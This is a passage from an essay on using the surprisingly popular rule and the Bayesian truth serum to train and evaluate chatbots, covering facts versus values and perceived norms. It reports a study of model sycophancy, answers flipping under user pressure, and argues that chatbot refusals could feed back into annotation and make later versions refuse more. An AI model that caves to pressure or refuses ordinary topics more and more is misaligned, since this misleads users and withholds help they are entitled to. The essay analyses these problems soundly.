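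Ai, Pan and colleagues' *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) used language models as the voters. The researchers calculated each model's expected answer from correlations between the models' answers, without asking any model for a prediction. They prove that, under their assumptions, the correct answer's expected lead is no larger under the surprisingly popular rule than under majority voting. They argue that this is because the rule corrects errors that most of a crowd shares, and strong models make fewer such errors than people do. In their tests, an inverted version of the rule did better than majority voting.

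Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, had a model predict its own answers rather than other people's. The model answered each true-or-false question several times while a user pressed for a particular view. Each time, it also predicted how its full set of answers would split between true and false. The training reward was the Bayesian truth serum score, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Training reduced how often the model changed its answer under pressure, from 23% to 4%, and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%.

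The predictions may not have caused the improvement. Another scoring method, which also rewards rarer answers more but collects no predictions, had much the same effect. The model was also predicting further samples of its own output, which is very different from predicting what people in Argentina think of each other. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) similarly trains models without correct answers. Its method rewards an answer for making other models' answers easier to predict, which doesn't require forecasting human opinion.

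### Questions of fact and questions of value

The two-worlds argument for the surprisingly popular rule requires a correct answer that affects how people vote. For example, more people would say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania if it were. On factual questions like this, an unexpectedly large minority may know something that the majority doesn't. Questions of taste or values, such as whether a chatbot should joke about religion, have no such answer. If 40% of people want the jokes and the group predicts 25%, the rule would choose the jokes and overrule the 60% who object, even though the unexpected support shows only that people have misjudged each other.

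In PsyPost's *In crowd wisdom, the 'surprisingly popular' answer can trump ignorance* (2017), Seung calls the rule "elitist" because it is meant to find people with expert knowledge. Favoring experts is an advantage when diagnosing skin lesions, but hard to justify when deciding whose preferences count.

Prelec and colleagues propose using the rule for some questions that nobody can check, such as artistic merit, legal disputes and what a different policy would have achieved. This makes sense to the extent that some people have relevant evidence that others lack. A developer could therefore use the rule to assess whether frank medical answers lead people to put off seeing a doctor. How much weight to give an adult's wish to know does not depend on such evidence, so the developer could ask people for their own preferences instead.

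The Bayesian truth serum is easier to defend on questions of value because it rewards honest answers without selecting a winning one. The developer still has to decide whether to follow the majority or protect a minority.

### Should an assistant follow perceived norms?

Even a chatbot with perfect information about people's private views can help its users by following what people expect of each other when the two differ. A norm lets people coordinate even if few of them care about its content, as when everyone joins the back of a queue. Someone who asks what to wear to a job interview abroad needs to know what interviewers expect. An interviewer who doesn't mind casual clothes may still reject a casually dressed applicant for fear that clients would mind. In such a case, s predicts the applicant's reception better than p does, and advice based on p could lead to the applicant's rejection.

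The argument against training AI on aggregate preferences is that mistaken beliefs alone can sustain a norm. Dawes's landlords, for example, were all willing to rent to unmarried couples but thought many other landlords were not. If a chatbot advised each landlord to do what other landlords seemed to expect, these couples would find fewer homes and landlords would see more evidence of a norm that none of them supported. One chatbot can give the same advice to millions of people, so it could do more to preserve such a norm than any single human adviser.

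Refusals could have a similar effect. People who see a chatbot decline to discuss a subject may conclude that most others find it improper. If the developer later asks them what share of people would accept such a discussion, their average guess could fall from 45% to 40%, even if nobody's private opinion had changed. The next version of the chatbot would then refuse more often.

The two sides disagree partly because they consider different people. Conforming may be the best choice for one user, who can't change what everyone else expects, but giving everyone the same advice sustains the expectation. What the norm achieves also matters. Any shared rule about which side of the road to drive on is better than none, but a norm against renting to unmarried couples solves no coordination problem. A chatbot that challenges a perceived norm also has to be right about private opinion. If it overstates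 how many people privately reject the norm, a user who trusts it could face hostility.

A chatbot giving advice can often report both facts instead of choosing between them. For instance, it could say that most landlords in a survey would rent to unmarried couples but expect other landlords to refuse. The user can then decide whether to take the risk. This requires reliable figures for both p and s, which nobody has collected for many groups and subjects.

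Reporting both facts still leaves open what the chatbot itself should refuse to do. If annotators decide this as representatives of the public, their authority comes from who they are, so their own views should count. An annotator who instead guesses what the majority thinks leaves out their own view and may get the majority's wrong. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate parts and choosing the appropriate role for annotators in each. A developer could do this by using answers to "Would you accept this answer?" to set limits on what the chatbot says, and answers to "What would people here expect?" only to improve its advice about etiquette.
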